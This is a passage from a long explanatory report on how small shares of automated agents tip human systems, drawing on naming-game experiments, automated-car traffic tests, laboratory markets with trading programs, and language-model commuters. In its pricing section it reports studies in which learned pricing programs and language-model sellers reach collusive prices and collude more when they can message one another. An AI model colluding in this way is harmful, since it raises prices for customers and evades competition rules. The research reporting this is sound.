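| 9.79% | 65% | 65% |
| 10% | 0% | none |

As the minority grows, a smaller shock is enough to push the population over the tipping point. When the minority reaches 9.79% of the population, the two states merge and disappear, leaving consensus on A as the only steady state. Just below that share, almost two-thirds of the population still know only the old name, so the name's popularity is a poor indicator of how close it is to collapse.

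In a finite population, chance can overturn the convention even when the minority is below critical mass. The expected time to overturn it grows exponentially with population size below critical mass, but only logarithmically above it. The threshold is therefore sharper in larger populations.

The change is also hard to reverse. Once everyone has adopted A, the population stays with A even if the committed minority leaves, because that consensus is stable without them. By contrast, a road's old instability returns if the automated cars leave.

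### Critical mass in human groups

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired group members at random and showed everyone the same picture of a face. Both partners typed a name for it. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw their partner's answer after each round but didn't know who the partner was or how large the group was.

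Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers switched to a single new name and entered it every time. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31%, most of the other players adopted it, and in groups just above the threshold, between 72 and 100% were using it by the end. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, one more confederate was enough for the new name to take over.

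This is good evidence that a threshold exists in a situation like this one, but weaker evidence for the exact figure, since there were only ten groups and the stakes were a few cents. Centola and colleagues say that 25% isn't universal.

Their result differs from the naming game's 10%, probably because the players had a longer memory. In the naming game, hearing A twice in a row can be enough to convert someone. The players' choices better fitted a rule of using whichever name had been most common in roughly the last 12 interactions. A random set of 12 partners contains a majority for A about once in 20,000 times if 10% of the population says A, but about once in 70 times if 25% does. People who switch to A then make further majorities more likely. In simulations of this rule, the critical mass was about 24%.

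### Why the estimates range so widely

*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) puts published estimates of the critical share between 3.5 and 40%. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates as low as 0.3%, and finds that among language models the threshold depends on which two conventions are competing. Much of this range reflects real differences between the situations studied.

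The updating rule alone can change the critical mass several-fold. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) reports that the critical mass in the naming game falls from about 10% to 7% if only the listener updates after each conversation. Under the majority rule, according to the *Supplementary Materials* to the study by Centola and colleagues, it is a little over 10% for people who remember four interactions and about 40% for people who remember 100. The same materials report that a minority of less than 10% is enough if people value the new convention twice as much as the old one.

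The threshold also depends on who talks to whom. In the same simulations, it drops slightly when each person has only a few contacts. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) describes a far more extreme case, in which one committed person out of 327 overturns a convention. People there talk in groups, and when a group could agree on a name, it does so only about a third of the time. Presumably this makes people who have heard the new name less likely to return to the old one. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) finds that a population is also easier to convert when it already holds many opinions.

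The highest estimates, 30 to 40%, come mainly from observations of women's representation in leadership. Observers couldn't set the size of the minority or hold other factors constant, so these estimates aren't comparable with the experiment's. The existence of a threshold seems more robust than its value. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, added two parameters to the model and still found a critical mass.

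An AI agent counts towards critical mass only if it never changes its choice and promotes the same alternative as the other committed agents. If 40% of agents behave this way, agents must make up 62.5% of the population for the committed ones to reach 25% of it. If a quarter of the population consists of committed agents divided equally among five alternatives, each alternative has only 5% behind it. Copies of one program that share a default setting could form a single block of 25% without anyone intending to change the convention.

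### When people are too slow to act as a brake

A small share of agents can account for most of a population's activity if agents act much faster than people. Suppose a market has 100 agents that each act every tenth of a second and 900 people who each act every ten seconds. Agents are 10% of the participants, but in ten seconds they take 10,000 actions while the people take 900, so agents account for about 92% of the activity. If no person can respond to a surprise within five seconds, agents make all of the responses in that time.

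This matters when the system depends on people to keep it stable. Suppose the agents' reactions to one another enlarge a price error by 2% every tenth of a second, and people could remove 5% in the same time if they responded immediately. The error would then shrink by about 3% every tenth of a second. But if people need five seconds to respond, the error grows to 2.7 times its original size before they begin, and if they need ten seconds, to 7.2 times. Larger errors might trigger automatic sales that people can no longer prevent.

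The critical share can therefore be far lower in a fast episode than on an ordinary day. It depends on how long the episode lasts compared with human reaction times, a boundary that researchers have tested in laboratory markets. Speed isn't harmful in itself, since fast agents that damp errors could end an episode before anyone noticed it. People can also leave standing orders to buy at a low price, which work at machine speed, and a pause in trading gives people time to return.

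### What happens when people adapt

The chain calculation assumes a linear response, in which doubling a disturbance doubles the reaction. This is reasonable for small changes in speed but fails in hard braking, and simulations in *L2 and L∞ stability analysis of heterogeneous traffic* (2016) show that such nonlinearities can be critical. The naming game assumes random mixing, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If agents mostly deal with other agents, a committed block may reach few of the people it needs to convert, though it could still take over a small community.

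All three mechanisms also assume that people's behavior stays the same as the agent share rises. That assumption is likely to fail first because people can change their habits within days. In the two-road game, people compensated for the agents by moving to the other road. In the naming experiment, players couldn't tell which partners were confederates. If people knew that some partners were programs that would never change, they might ignore them, which would raise the critical mass, or give in sooner, which would lower it.

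Adaptation can therefore change the critical share before the agent share reaches it. If drivers became more careful around automated cars and *g* fell from 1.05 to 1.03, the critical share in the chain would drop from 18% to 12%. If smoother traffic made them less attentive and *g* rose to 1.10, the critical share would rise to 30%, and a road that had been stable with 25% automated cars would become unstable even though that percentage had not changed.

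## Road experiments with automated cars among human drivers

Drivers can produce a traffic jam without an accident, a junction or a closed lane. In dense traffic, a slight slowdown can grow from car to car until cars further back stop. Cars leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam travels backwards along the road. Traffic engineers call this a stop-and-go wave.

Experiments on circular tracks show most clearly that drivers' behaviour alone can cause a jam. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reviews this work, beginning with a 2008 experiment in which the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues had 22 people drive round a closed loop with no obstacle. Traffic flowed evenly at first, then small fluctuations in people's driving grew into a jam. A ring suits this test because it has no entrances, exits or bottlenecks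 that could explain a jam.

### One controlled car on a ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the experiment with one car whose speed they could control. A line of 21 or 22 cars drove round a single-lane circular track 260 metres long. The researchers told the drivers to drive as if in rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they wouldn't smooth out the waves themselves. The drivers knew that one car would switch modes, but the researchers asked them not to guess when. Each run began with ordinary driving, and the researchers let a wave persist for at least 45 seconds before the controlled car changed its behaviour.

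The automated car tried to travel at the average speed of the traffic. In a stop-and-go wave, an ordinary driver speeds up to close a gap and then has to brake on reaching the next cluster of cars. A car that holds the average speed covers the same distance in the same time, but it lets the gap ahead grow and shrink as the car in front speeds up and slows down. This gives the drivers behind it a steady car to follow.

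In experiment A, software held a speed that the researchers chose, unless the gap to the car ahead became too short. When both cars were moving at the same speed, the software kept to the chosen speed at gaps above 6 metres and commanded a stop below 4.5 metres. In experiment B, a trained human driver tried to hold a chosen speed using an ordinary speedometer. In experiment C, the software set its own target speed by averaging the car's speed over the previous 38 seconds, roughly one lap, and adding as much as 1 metre per second if the car had fallen behind.

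| | A: software, chosen speed | B: human driver, chosen speed | C: software, own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel use (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 (−43%) | 21.8 → 17.0 (−22%) | 29.0 → 20.9 (−28%) |
| Hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 (−99%) | 9.50 → 2.27 (−76%) | 9.66 → 2.47 (−74%) |
| Speed variation (standard deviation, m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 (−81%) | 2.36 → 1.19 (−50%) | 3.85 → 1.74 (−55%) |
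| Flow (cars per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 (+14%) | 1,828 → 2,008 (+10%) | 1,755 → 1,711 (−3%) |

*All cars on the ring, during the first wave and during the best period of control.*

The figures for A and B look better than the full results because they use only the best of several speed settings. Over the whole time the car was under control, fuel use was about 33% lower than during the first wave in A and 20% lower in B. C had only one controlled period, so its figure stays at 28%. The choice of speed mattered a lot. In experiment A, the car matched the traffic almost exactly at 7.5 metres per second and the wave disappeared, but at 8 metres per second it kept catching up with the car in front and a wave came back.

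Stern and colleagues ran each method once, for seven to ten minutes, so the differences between A, B and C could be due to chance. The effect itself is more convincing, because when the driver in experiment B went back to ordinary driving, the wave returned and fuel use rose to 21.6 litres per 100 km, almost exactly its earlier level. Experiment B also shows that the benefit comes from how the car is driven, which a person can learn, rather than from automation.

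One car in 21 or 22 is just under 5% of traffic. Stern and colleagues conclude that a single automated car can control the flow of at least 20 human-driven cars around it. But a ring makes this control easier, because any disturbance reaches the automated car within a lap.

### Cruise control that amplifies disturbances

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed but slows down to keep a gap from the car ahead. It already measures what the ring-road software needed, so millions of drivers could in principle use it to calm traffic. But Gunter and colleagues tested seven systems on sale in 2018 and found that all of them amplify disturbances. They recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving in cars from two manufacturers, with each car following a leader through a fixed series of speed changes. They then fitted a mathematical model to each car's responses and checked whether the model was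 string stable, meaning that disturbances would not grow as they passed from car to car. None of the seven systems was string stable at either the shortest or the longest gap setting.

In a road test, seven identical cars followed a leader travelling at 50 mph, with their cruise control set to the shortest gap. When the leader slowed by 6 mph, each following car slowed more than the one in front, until the last had slowed by about 25 mph. That car's speed fell below the minimum for its cruise control, which returned control to the driver. If every car contributed equally, each amplified the disturbance by about 23%. A model fitted to tests with two cars had predicted a final drop of 21 mph, so tests on pairs can understate the slowdown in a longer line.

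Later tests by other teams, which Korbmacher and colleagues summarise, mostly agree:

- Five cars from four manufacturers, on a Swedish test track, took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond to the car ahead and were string unstable.
- Ten cars on a Hungarian proving ground also amplified disturbances.
- Seven cars drove almost 500 km together on public roads, where lines of more than three or four became unstable enough to risk collisions.
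- Three cars using ACC between two human drivers made both stability and energy use worse.

Korbmacher and colleagues blame the instability on slow responses, which they attribute to manufacturers' preference for a comfortable ride. A longer gap gives a slow system more time to react, and it restored stability in some of the tests. But longer gaps could also reduce the number of cars a road can carry. A study of eight drivers found that ACC left more space than people do in dense traffic.

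These results don't prove that ACC makes traffic worse. Gunter and colleagues didn't test human drivers for comparison, and they caution that these systems might still amplify disturbances less than people do. The ring-road experiments show that people amplify them too.

By the chain calculation, if 100 human drivers in a line each amplify a small disturbance by 5%, replacing five of them with automated cars that each damp it by 20% cuts its final size by about three-quarters. If the five automated cars instead amplify it by 23% each, its final size is more than double that in the all-human line. A 5% share of automated cars can therefore calm traffic or disturb it, depending on their controllers.

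### Whether newer systems do better

Most of these test cars are now old. Korbmacher and colleagues concluded in April 2025 that commercial ACC still wasn't string stable, but most of the tests they cite of commercial systems are from 2021 or earlier.

Electric cars may perform better because their motors respond quickly and can also slow the car smoothly. Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, compared electric and combustion cars using ACC. The electric cars drove more smoothly and had over 85% fewer critical safety events, even though they followed more closely. But the study reanalyses OpenACC, a collection of European tests published in 2021. It also splits each line of cars into pairs, so it doesn't directly measure how a disturbance grows along the line. An electric motor doesn't guarantee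 stability either. An earlier test by Gunter and colleagues found that the ACC in a luxury electric car was string unstable.

Neither the 2025 review nor the 2026 reanalysis tested a current car model, so their results don't show how cars sold in 2025 or 2026 behave. They are still a reason to test new driver-assistance systems in long lines of cars before assuming that the systems help.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

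The ring-road results left open whether a few controlled cars could also calm traffic on a busy motorway. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, Mcquade and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest test of this idea, which ran on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, from 14 to 18 November 2022. Four universities worked with Nissan and the state transport department and used 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*.

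*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025) describes the control system's two layers. A central program combined live traffic data with reports from the test cars and sent the cars target speeds over the mobile network. Software in each car then tried to follow them. On the Nissans, this software could change only the speed and gap settings of the car's own cruise control. The researchers had trained it in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. If the approach works, better instructions for existing cruise control may be enough to calm traffic, without new hardware in every car.

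#### How much of the traffic the test cars made up

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) gives the expected share of test cars as 1 to 3%, or one for every 30 to 100 human drivers. A system of 276 roadside cameras tracked every vehicle on a 4.2-mile stretch of the road. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that the test cars produced about 1% of the week's position records. That figure covers both directions of travel, but the special controllers were meant to work only on the way into Nashville. The share of vehicles using them was probably higher than 1% at the busiest times on that side of the road and lower on average over the week.

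The controllers also had little time to work as intended. On Monday, more than 80 cars used ordinary adaptive cruise control. Bad weather stopped the main fleet on Tuesday. The controllers ran on Wednesday, but the central program was offline for about ten minutes, and on Thursday it responded slowly or not at all. Friday was the only day when all 100 cars ran with that fault corrected.

#### What happened to the traffic behind them

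Nobody knows how traffic would have flowed on those mornings without the test cars. Comparing days doesn't settle this, because traffic varies a lot from day to day and the bad weather may have affected the one morning without controlled cars. Jang and colleagues instead compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest active test car. Speeds varied less and fuel use per unit of time was lower close behind one. In slower traffic on Friday morning, a combined measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 29% smaller within 300 metres of a test car than between 300 and 600 metres.

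A calming effect would produce this pattern, but other explanations are possible. The test cars weren't spread at random across lanes and times, so the traffic near them may have differed even without their influence. Vehicles close behind them were also slower on average, and a slower car can burn less fuel per second without using less per mile. Jang and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary. They also report a 9% improvement in fuel economy, but from a simulation in which 4% of cars were controlled.

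Hayat and colleagues examined a single Toyota RAV4 with a different controller as it met one wave on Wednesday morning. They compared the traffic behind it with traffic up to 1,400 metres ahead, which it couldn't have affected.

| Vehicles behind the controlled car | Change in variance of speed |
|---|---|
| Within 200 m | −58% |
| Within 400 m | −52% |
| Within 600 m | −52% |
| Within 800 m | −41% |
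| Within 1,000 m | −22% |
| Within 1,400 m | +5% |

In a lane without a controlled car, the same wave continued through the whole area, which makes it more likely that the car caused the difference, although the comparison covers only one car and one wave. The effect was also weaker than in the three ring experiments, where the standard deviation fell by 50 to 81%. Here the variance fell by 52%, which is a 31% fall in the standard deviation because variance is the square of the standard deviation.

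The distance the effect lasted gives a rough idea of how many controlled cars a motorway would need. If cars in slow traffic are 25 metres apart, one controlled car every 600 metres in each lane makes up about 4% of the traffic. The organisers expected a smaller share on Interstate 24, so a weak effect on the road as a whole would not mean the method had failed.

The cameras have kept recording since the test. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses more than 500,000 vehicle paths from nine weeks of morning traffic between May and July 2024 to study how much pollution smoother driving could avoid. These recordings can show the potential gain from removing the waves, but not how much of that gain a given share of controlled cars would achieve.

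### Lane changes and untested shares

Drivers on a ring cannot change lanes, but lane changes on a motorway could either help or hinder the damping of waves. A controlled car absorbs a wave by leaving a gap, and a driver from the next lane may move into it, forcing the controlled car to brake. But that driver also leaves a gap behind, which can damp a wave in the other lane. Stern and colleagues therefore called for experiments on roads with several lanes. The Interstate 24 test included lane changes, but it covered only one small range of shares of controlled cars and had no comparable road to measure against.

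No physical experiment has raised the share of automated cars from 0 to 100% in open traffic. Existing tests cover shares of just under 5% on a circular track, a few per cent at most on a motorway, and almost 100% in lines of cars using adaptive cruise control. Joining these results into one curve would be a mistake because the controllers and roads differed between tests. None of the tests lasted long enough for other drivers to change their habits.

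Measuring how the effects change with the share of automated cars would require a very large experiment on a real road. The organisers of the Interstate 24 test trained 170 drivers to keep up to 100 cars on the road. If 100 cars make up 1 to 3% of traffic, a 50% share would require roughly 1,700 to 5,000 cars.

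## Laboratory markets shared by people and trading or pricing programs

The share of programs is far easier to change in a laboratory market than on a road, because replacing one of eight human traders with a program raises it from zero to 12.5%.

Many of these experiments use a double auction, in which buyers and sellers can make offers or accept someone else's at any time. Most large financial exchanges work similarly. The economist Vernon Smith pioneered laboratory versions around 1960. Researchers privately give each buyer a maximum price per unit and each seller a minimum. Participants earn the difference between their limit and the trade price.

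Researchers set the most each buyer can pay and the least each seller can accept, so they know what an efficient market would do. Suppose three buyers can pay up to 90, 70 and 50, and three sellers need at least 40, 60 and 80. At any price between 60 and 70, two buyers and two sellers want to trade, and together they gain 60. If instead the 90 buyer trades with the 80 seller, the 70 buyer with the 60 seller, and the 50 buyer with the 40 seller, everybody trades but the total gain is only 30. Efficiency is the fraction of the maximum possible gain that traders achieve, which in this case is 50%.

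A program in such a market receives its own limits and sends offers through the same software as people, so people usually can't tell whom they are trading with. *Exploring the “robot phase transition” in experimental human-algorithmic markets* (Cartlidge and Cliff, 2012) reports that IBM researchers ran the first such experiment in 2001 and that their programs consistently made more profit than people did.

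### Do fast programs stop trading with people?

In early 2012, Neil Johnson and colleagues argued from stock-price data that market behavior changes abruptly at timescales below about a second. People can't react that quickly, so programs trade only with one another, and prices show sudden swings that the researchers called fractures. In *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets*, Cartlidge and Cliff named this change the robot phase transition and tested whether it would appear in a laboratory.

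Each of their markets ran for ten minutes with six people and six programs. Each group had three buyers and three sellers, and every person had a program counterpart with identical limits. If traders met at random, about half of all trades would be between two people or two programs. The actual share was 47.5% in markets where the programs acted every 10 seconds, 53.5% at 5 seconds, 54.2% at 1 second and 58.5% at 0.1 seconds. Only the last was clearly different from half.

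This supports a milder version of the hypothesis. People and programs traded less with each other as the programs got faster, but the change was gradual, and more than 40% of trades were still between a person and a program at the highest speed. Prices settled to within about 1% of the efficient level at every speed. The programs earned between 0.4% and 1.8% more than the people. Earlier experiments by the same team had shown no such advantage, but Cartlidge and Cliff found that a bug in the trading program had distorted those results.

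The design couldn't test the more worrying claim about fractures, because each participant could only buy or only sell, within strict limits. The programs could also wake early when a new order or trade appeared, so their actual speeds probably differed less than their settings did. Because programs always made up half of the traders, the experiment also couldn't test whether a larger share of programs would separate the two groups more.

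### One program among eight traders

A single program can change a market if it trades with everyone. In *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023) replaced one of eight traders with a program that started with 12 of the 40 shares. At the end of each round, a share was worth 20 or 80 points, plus 10 if one of five particular traders held it, so the group gained 10 points whenever one of those five bought a share from one of the other three. Partway through the round, a public announcement revealed whether the basic value was 20 or 80.

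The large trader was either a person or one of two programs. One program only accepted other traders' offers. If somebody was offering a share at 60 when the announcement put its value at 80, the program bought it before the seller could withdraw the offer. The other program continually posted its own prices for buying and selling, which gave people more chances to trade.

| Large trader | Possible gains achieved | Average earnings of the other traders |
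|---|---|---|
| Person | 35% | – |
| Program that accepts offers | 43% | Lower |
| Program that posts offers | 60% | About the same |

The difference between 35 and 43% could be due to chance. The rise to 60% is a real improvement, but almost all of the gain went to the program. Neither program made people better off on average, though some people gained. In all-human markets, people who scored high on a reasoning test had median earnings 15% above those of people who scored low. With a program present, the gap was 6%, and low scorers earned more than low scorers in all-human markets.

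Both programs also made prices steadier and more accurate, so a regulator who looked only at prices would have missed the loss to people shown in the second row. The program that accepted offers made 49% more profit than the one that posted them, which gives firms a reason to choose the type that helps the market less.

Participants knew that the large trader was a program but not how it worked. They had the same information about both programs, so the difference between 43% and 60% must come from what the programs did. The comparison with all-human markets is harder to interpret, because knowing that a program was present may also have changed how people traded.

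### Bubbles with programs, and with none

Expecting programs to trade can affect how people behave in a market even when no programs are present. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015), in *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, studied a market in which a share pays an average dividend of 24 points in each of 15 rounds and is then worthless. Its value starts at 360 points and falls by 24 each round. Participants had a printed table of these values, but in markets like this people usually bid the price well above the share's value before the price crashes.

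The researchers compared two sets of 12 markets, each with six people and no program. They told the people in one set that all the traders were human, and the people in the other that a program might be taking part. Prices stayed closer to the share's value in the second set, by an estimated 15 to 44% of the average mispricing. Perhaps people expected a program to be more rational than they were, or found trading less exciting. The effect may not be general, since all the participants were men, most of them students. *Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024) cites two other experiments in which announcing a possible program didn't make prices more accurate.

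Real programs can make bubbles larger. Cominelli, Rho and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in hybrid financial markets*, compared markets of eight traders in which zero, four or seven were programs. For an asset whose value declined, the average gap between price and value exceeded that in all-human markets by 95% of the asset's value with four programs and by 160% with seven. For an asset with a constant value, four programs made almost no difference. The result reflects the programs' behavior as much as their share, because all but two programs in each mixed market imitated inexperienced traders. It is also less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because there were only three all-human markets and the analysis counted each of their 15 rounds as a separate observation.

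Asparouhova and colleagues let participants decide how much of their trading to automate. In 13 sessions, people could trade by hand and also launch simple programs that posted or accepted offers around a price they chose. In four other sessions, they could only trade by hand. Nearly every session had eight people. When programs were available, they were involved in two-thirds to four-fifths of trades, yet bubbles were as large and as frequent as without them.

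In the early rounds, the gap between the best buying and selling prices was wider in sessions with programs, and there were more flash events, in which the price jumps or plunges and then quickly recovers. The researchers had predicted this because people would not yet know what sort of programs the others were using. But other differences may have contributed, since all the manual sessions took place in 2017, while nine of the 13 with programs took place in 2022 and 2023 on updated software. And because participants chose how much to automate, the experiment can't show what would have happened with less automation.

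People who used programs earned no more on average than people who didn't, but those who combined programs with manual trading did earn more. Total earnings in these markets depend only on the dividends, so their extra profit came from everyone else.

### Pricing programs among two or three sellers

Pricing experiments have covered every mix of human and program sellers, from all human to all program, though only in tiny markets. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025), two or three sellers who couldn't communicate competed for 60 simulated customers. The customers bought from the cheapest seller, as long as the price was no more than 4. Competition should drive the price down to 1, but the sellers earn the most together if they all charge 4.

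| Number of programs | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 3.97 | 2.48 |
| 3 | – | 2.26 |

*Average market price. The markets without people are simulations.*

In markets with two sellers, the price showed no clear difference when one seller was a program, but rose almost to its maximum when both were. Petrol stations in Germany show a similar pattern. With three sellers, the price fell when one was a program, though this fall is only weakly significant, and clearly rose again when two were.

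The program's strategy explains this pattern. The program had learned by trial and error in simulated markets against other programs, and its strategy stayed fixed when it faced people. It charged 4 if every seller had charged 4 or every seller had charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise it charged 1. After a seller undercut the others, the price could recover only once all the sellers had charged 1 in the same round. One person facing two programs could bring this about alone. Two people facing one program had to both charge 1 in the same round and then both charge 4 in the next, and most pairs failed to do so.

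Some people worked out how to exploit the programs. Against two programs, a person could charge 1 in one round, which brought both programs back to 4, and then undercut them at 3 in the next. This earned 20 points in the first round and 180 in the second, an average of 100, compared with 80 for cooperating by always charging 4. Against a single program, the same strategy averaged 105 points, less than the 120 from cooperating. Werner estimates that by the last game, 61% of people cooperated when facing one program and 48% when facing two.

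Groups of three people also raised their prices with experience, from an average of 1.57 in their first game to 2.40 in their third, which was about as much as groups of three programs charged. The danger of a market dominated by programs was therefore greatest when compared with a market of people new to the game.

#### The same share with the opposite effect

A single program among three sellers can also raise prices. In the experiment in *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021), sellers chose between a high and a low price. The program started with the high price. After that, it charged the high price if both rivals had just done so, half the time if only one had, and never if neither had. This made it easier for prices to recover from a cut than with Werner's program, where every seller first had to drop to the lowest price.

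The researchers also varied what people knew. Some knew for certain whether a program was present, while others knew only that there was a 50% chance that one was.

| | No program | One program |
|---|---|---|
| People unsure | 19% | 34% |
| People certain | 26% | 28% |

*How often sellers chose the high price, over three games.*

The program made a clear difference only when people were unsure whether it was present. Its apparent effect shrank from 15 percentage points to 2 when they knew, but the experiment was too small to tell whether that drop was due to chance. Normann and Sternberg found no significant effect of knowledge itself, which is therefore weak evidence that knowledge doesn't matter. People were poor at detecting the program. On average, they put the chance that one was present at 58% when there was none and 46% when there was one, apparently because they associated cooperation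 with humans.

Customers paid more when a program was present, and sellers as a group earned more. But the firm with the program earned less than its rivals, who could undercut it while it was still charging the high price, so no firm would want to be the first to adopt it.

In both experiments, customers pay the lowest price that any seller offers. A single program can therefore lower the market price by itself, but it can raise the price only if the human sellers raise their prices too. That is why prices were highest when all the sellers were programs, and why the effect of a single program depended on how easily people could coordinate with it.

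Real firms can also choose whether to use a program. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) gave participants that choice, using a program that had learned to collude. Some could hand over their pricing at the start of a game, and others received recommendations that they could override. In both cases, prices were lower than when people set them without help.

### Language models as opponents

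Most of these trading and pricing programs follow fixed rules and predate today's AI agents. Experiments in which people trade or set prices against language-model agents are still rare. More is known about markets that contain only language models. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that prices stayed close to an asset's value in a setting where people produce bubbles. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language-model sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that innocent-looking changes to their instructions affected how far above it they went. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded more when they could message one another.

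These results describe a share of 100%, which can be a poor guide to mixed markets, as Werner's experiment with three sellers showed.

Studies that include people often do not put them in the same market as the models. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people with several language models in identical bargaining games. The two groups achieved similar total gains, although the models traded more cautiously. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* examines auctions between people and language models but uses software in place of real people.

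*Human Trust of AI Agents*, a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, summarises an experiment in which people played a guessing game for money against other people and against language models. In this type of game, the guess closest to a set fraction of the average wins, so players who expect everyone to reason perfectly should choose zero. People chose lower numbers against language models, mainly because more of them chose zero. If traders in a market prone to bubbles also expected language models to reason perfectly, they might bid less for an overpriced share, whether or not the models did.

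## Experiments that vary the share of language-model agents in human groups

Most research on how groups coordinate has studied either people or AI systems, not both together, according to a review by Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*. Experiments that vary the share of language-model agents in human groups are rarer still. The two-road game is the most informative so far because Ezaki and colleagues ran eight groups at each of three mixed shares, and the cost formula for the roads gives the best result any group could have reached.

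### How one sentence filled one road

In the main agent-only runs, 50 agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini commuted for 60 days. Each day, an agent saw the rules, the road it had taken and its travel time on each of the previous five days, and a traffic broadcast. The researchers also prompted it to consider how other drivers might react. They compared four types of broadcast.

| Broadcast | Agents changing road each day | Average journey (minutes) |
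|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 66% | 71 |
| Tip naming the road that was emptier yesterday | 71% | 64 |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 7% | 95 |

*Medians of ten runs.*

Without a broadcast, the agents crowded onto the same road. In one run, 29 agents were on the slower road and 21 on the faster one. The next day, all 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, which put 48 of the 50 agents on the same road. After that, the crowd moved back and forth between the two roads.

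The warning stopped this movement but kept most agents on the same road. If road B is emptier, the broadcast recommends B but adds that many drivers may switch to it, so the agents expect B to fill up and stay on A. B remains the emptier road, and the next day's broadcast is the same. On average, about 96% of the agents used one road. When 47 agents were on one road and three on the other, each of the 47 spent 95 minutes travelling. Any one of them could have cut that to 26 minutes by switching while the others stayed.

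The agents didn't learn from experience to correct the mistake. In groups of 20, they switched roads only 3% of the time after a slow journey, and those that had tried the empty road almost always went back to the crowded one the next day. The crowding persisted in all ten runs when the researchers extended them to 100 days. Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning reduced the average journey only to 86 minutes. When those times replaced the warning, nearly every agent switched to the other road on the first day, but the average then fell to around 70 minutes.

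People who received the same tip and warning stayed split almost evenly between the two roads. Travel time across six groups of 20 averaged 62 minutes, about what it would be if everyone chose by coin toss. Some people habitually took the recommended road and others habitually avoided it, so their habits largely cancelled out. Only 11 of 120 people followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of days, compared with 98 of 100 agents. The instructions may explain part of this difference, since the researchers asked only the agents to anticipate other drivers' reactions.

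### People can offset the agents up to a share of half

Ezaki and colleagues then formed 24 mixed groups of 20 members, each with 5, 10 or 15 agents. Everyone received the tip and the warning for 40 days. The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, so the outcome depended on whether the people used it.

Imbalance is how far a road's share of the commuters is from one half. It is 0 when the roads carry equal numbers and 0.5 when everyone is on one road. If all *K* agents take the same road, that road carries at least *K*/20 of the commuters. As in the first section's example, people can balance the roads until that fraction exceeds one half. Beyond that, the best they can do is all take the other road. The smallest possible imbalance is therefore

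max(0, *K*/20 − ½)

| Agents among 20 | Smallest possible imbalance | Imbalance if people hadn't adapted | Actual imbalance | Average journey, everyone | Average journey, agents | Average journey, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 61.9 | 66.5 | 57.2 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 71.0 | 80.2 | 43.5 |

*Journeys in minutes. The third column assumes that people and agents follow the tip as often as they did in separate groups.*

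In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people brought the imbalance very close to the smallest possible value. One or two agents sometimes strayed from the crowded road, which lowered that minimum slightly, to 0.238, and the actual imbalance was 0.259. Groups of 20 agents with no people averaged about 96 minutes per journey, so including five people saved 25 minutes.

People seem to have learned this from their own journeys. With 15 agents in the group, the broadcast recommended the same road every day, and that road stayed fast. The share of people taking it rose from about 62% on days 2 to 5 to 95% on days 31 to 40. They didn't need to know how many agents there were, and most had little idea, because the researchers had told them only that some players were AI. When asked afterwards, people estimated the agent share at 63%, 67% and 69% on average in groups where it was 25%, 50% and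 75%.

The limit of one half applies when there are two equal roads and all the agents take the same one. If a fraction *q* of the agents take the same road, people can keep the roads balanced until agents exceed 1/(2*q*) of the traffic. For example, the limit is 71% if 70% of the agents take the same road. Adding roads lowers the limit. With four equal roads, it is 25% if all the agents take the same one.

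No group had an agent share between 50 and 75%, so the experiment couldn't confirm exactly where the curve bends.

### Who pays for the imbalance

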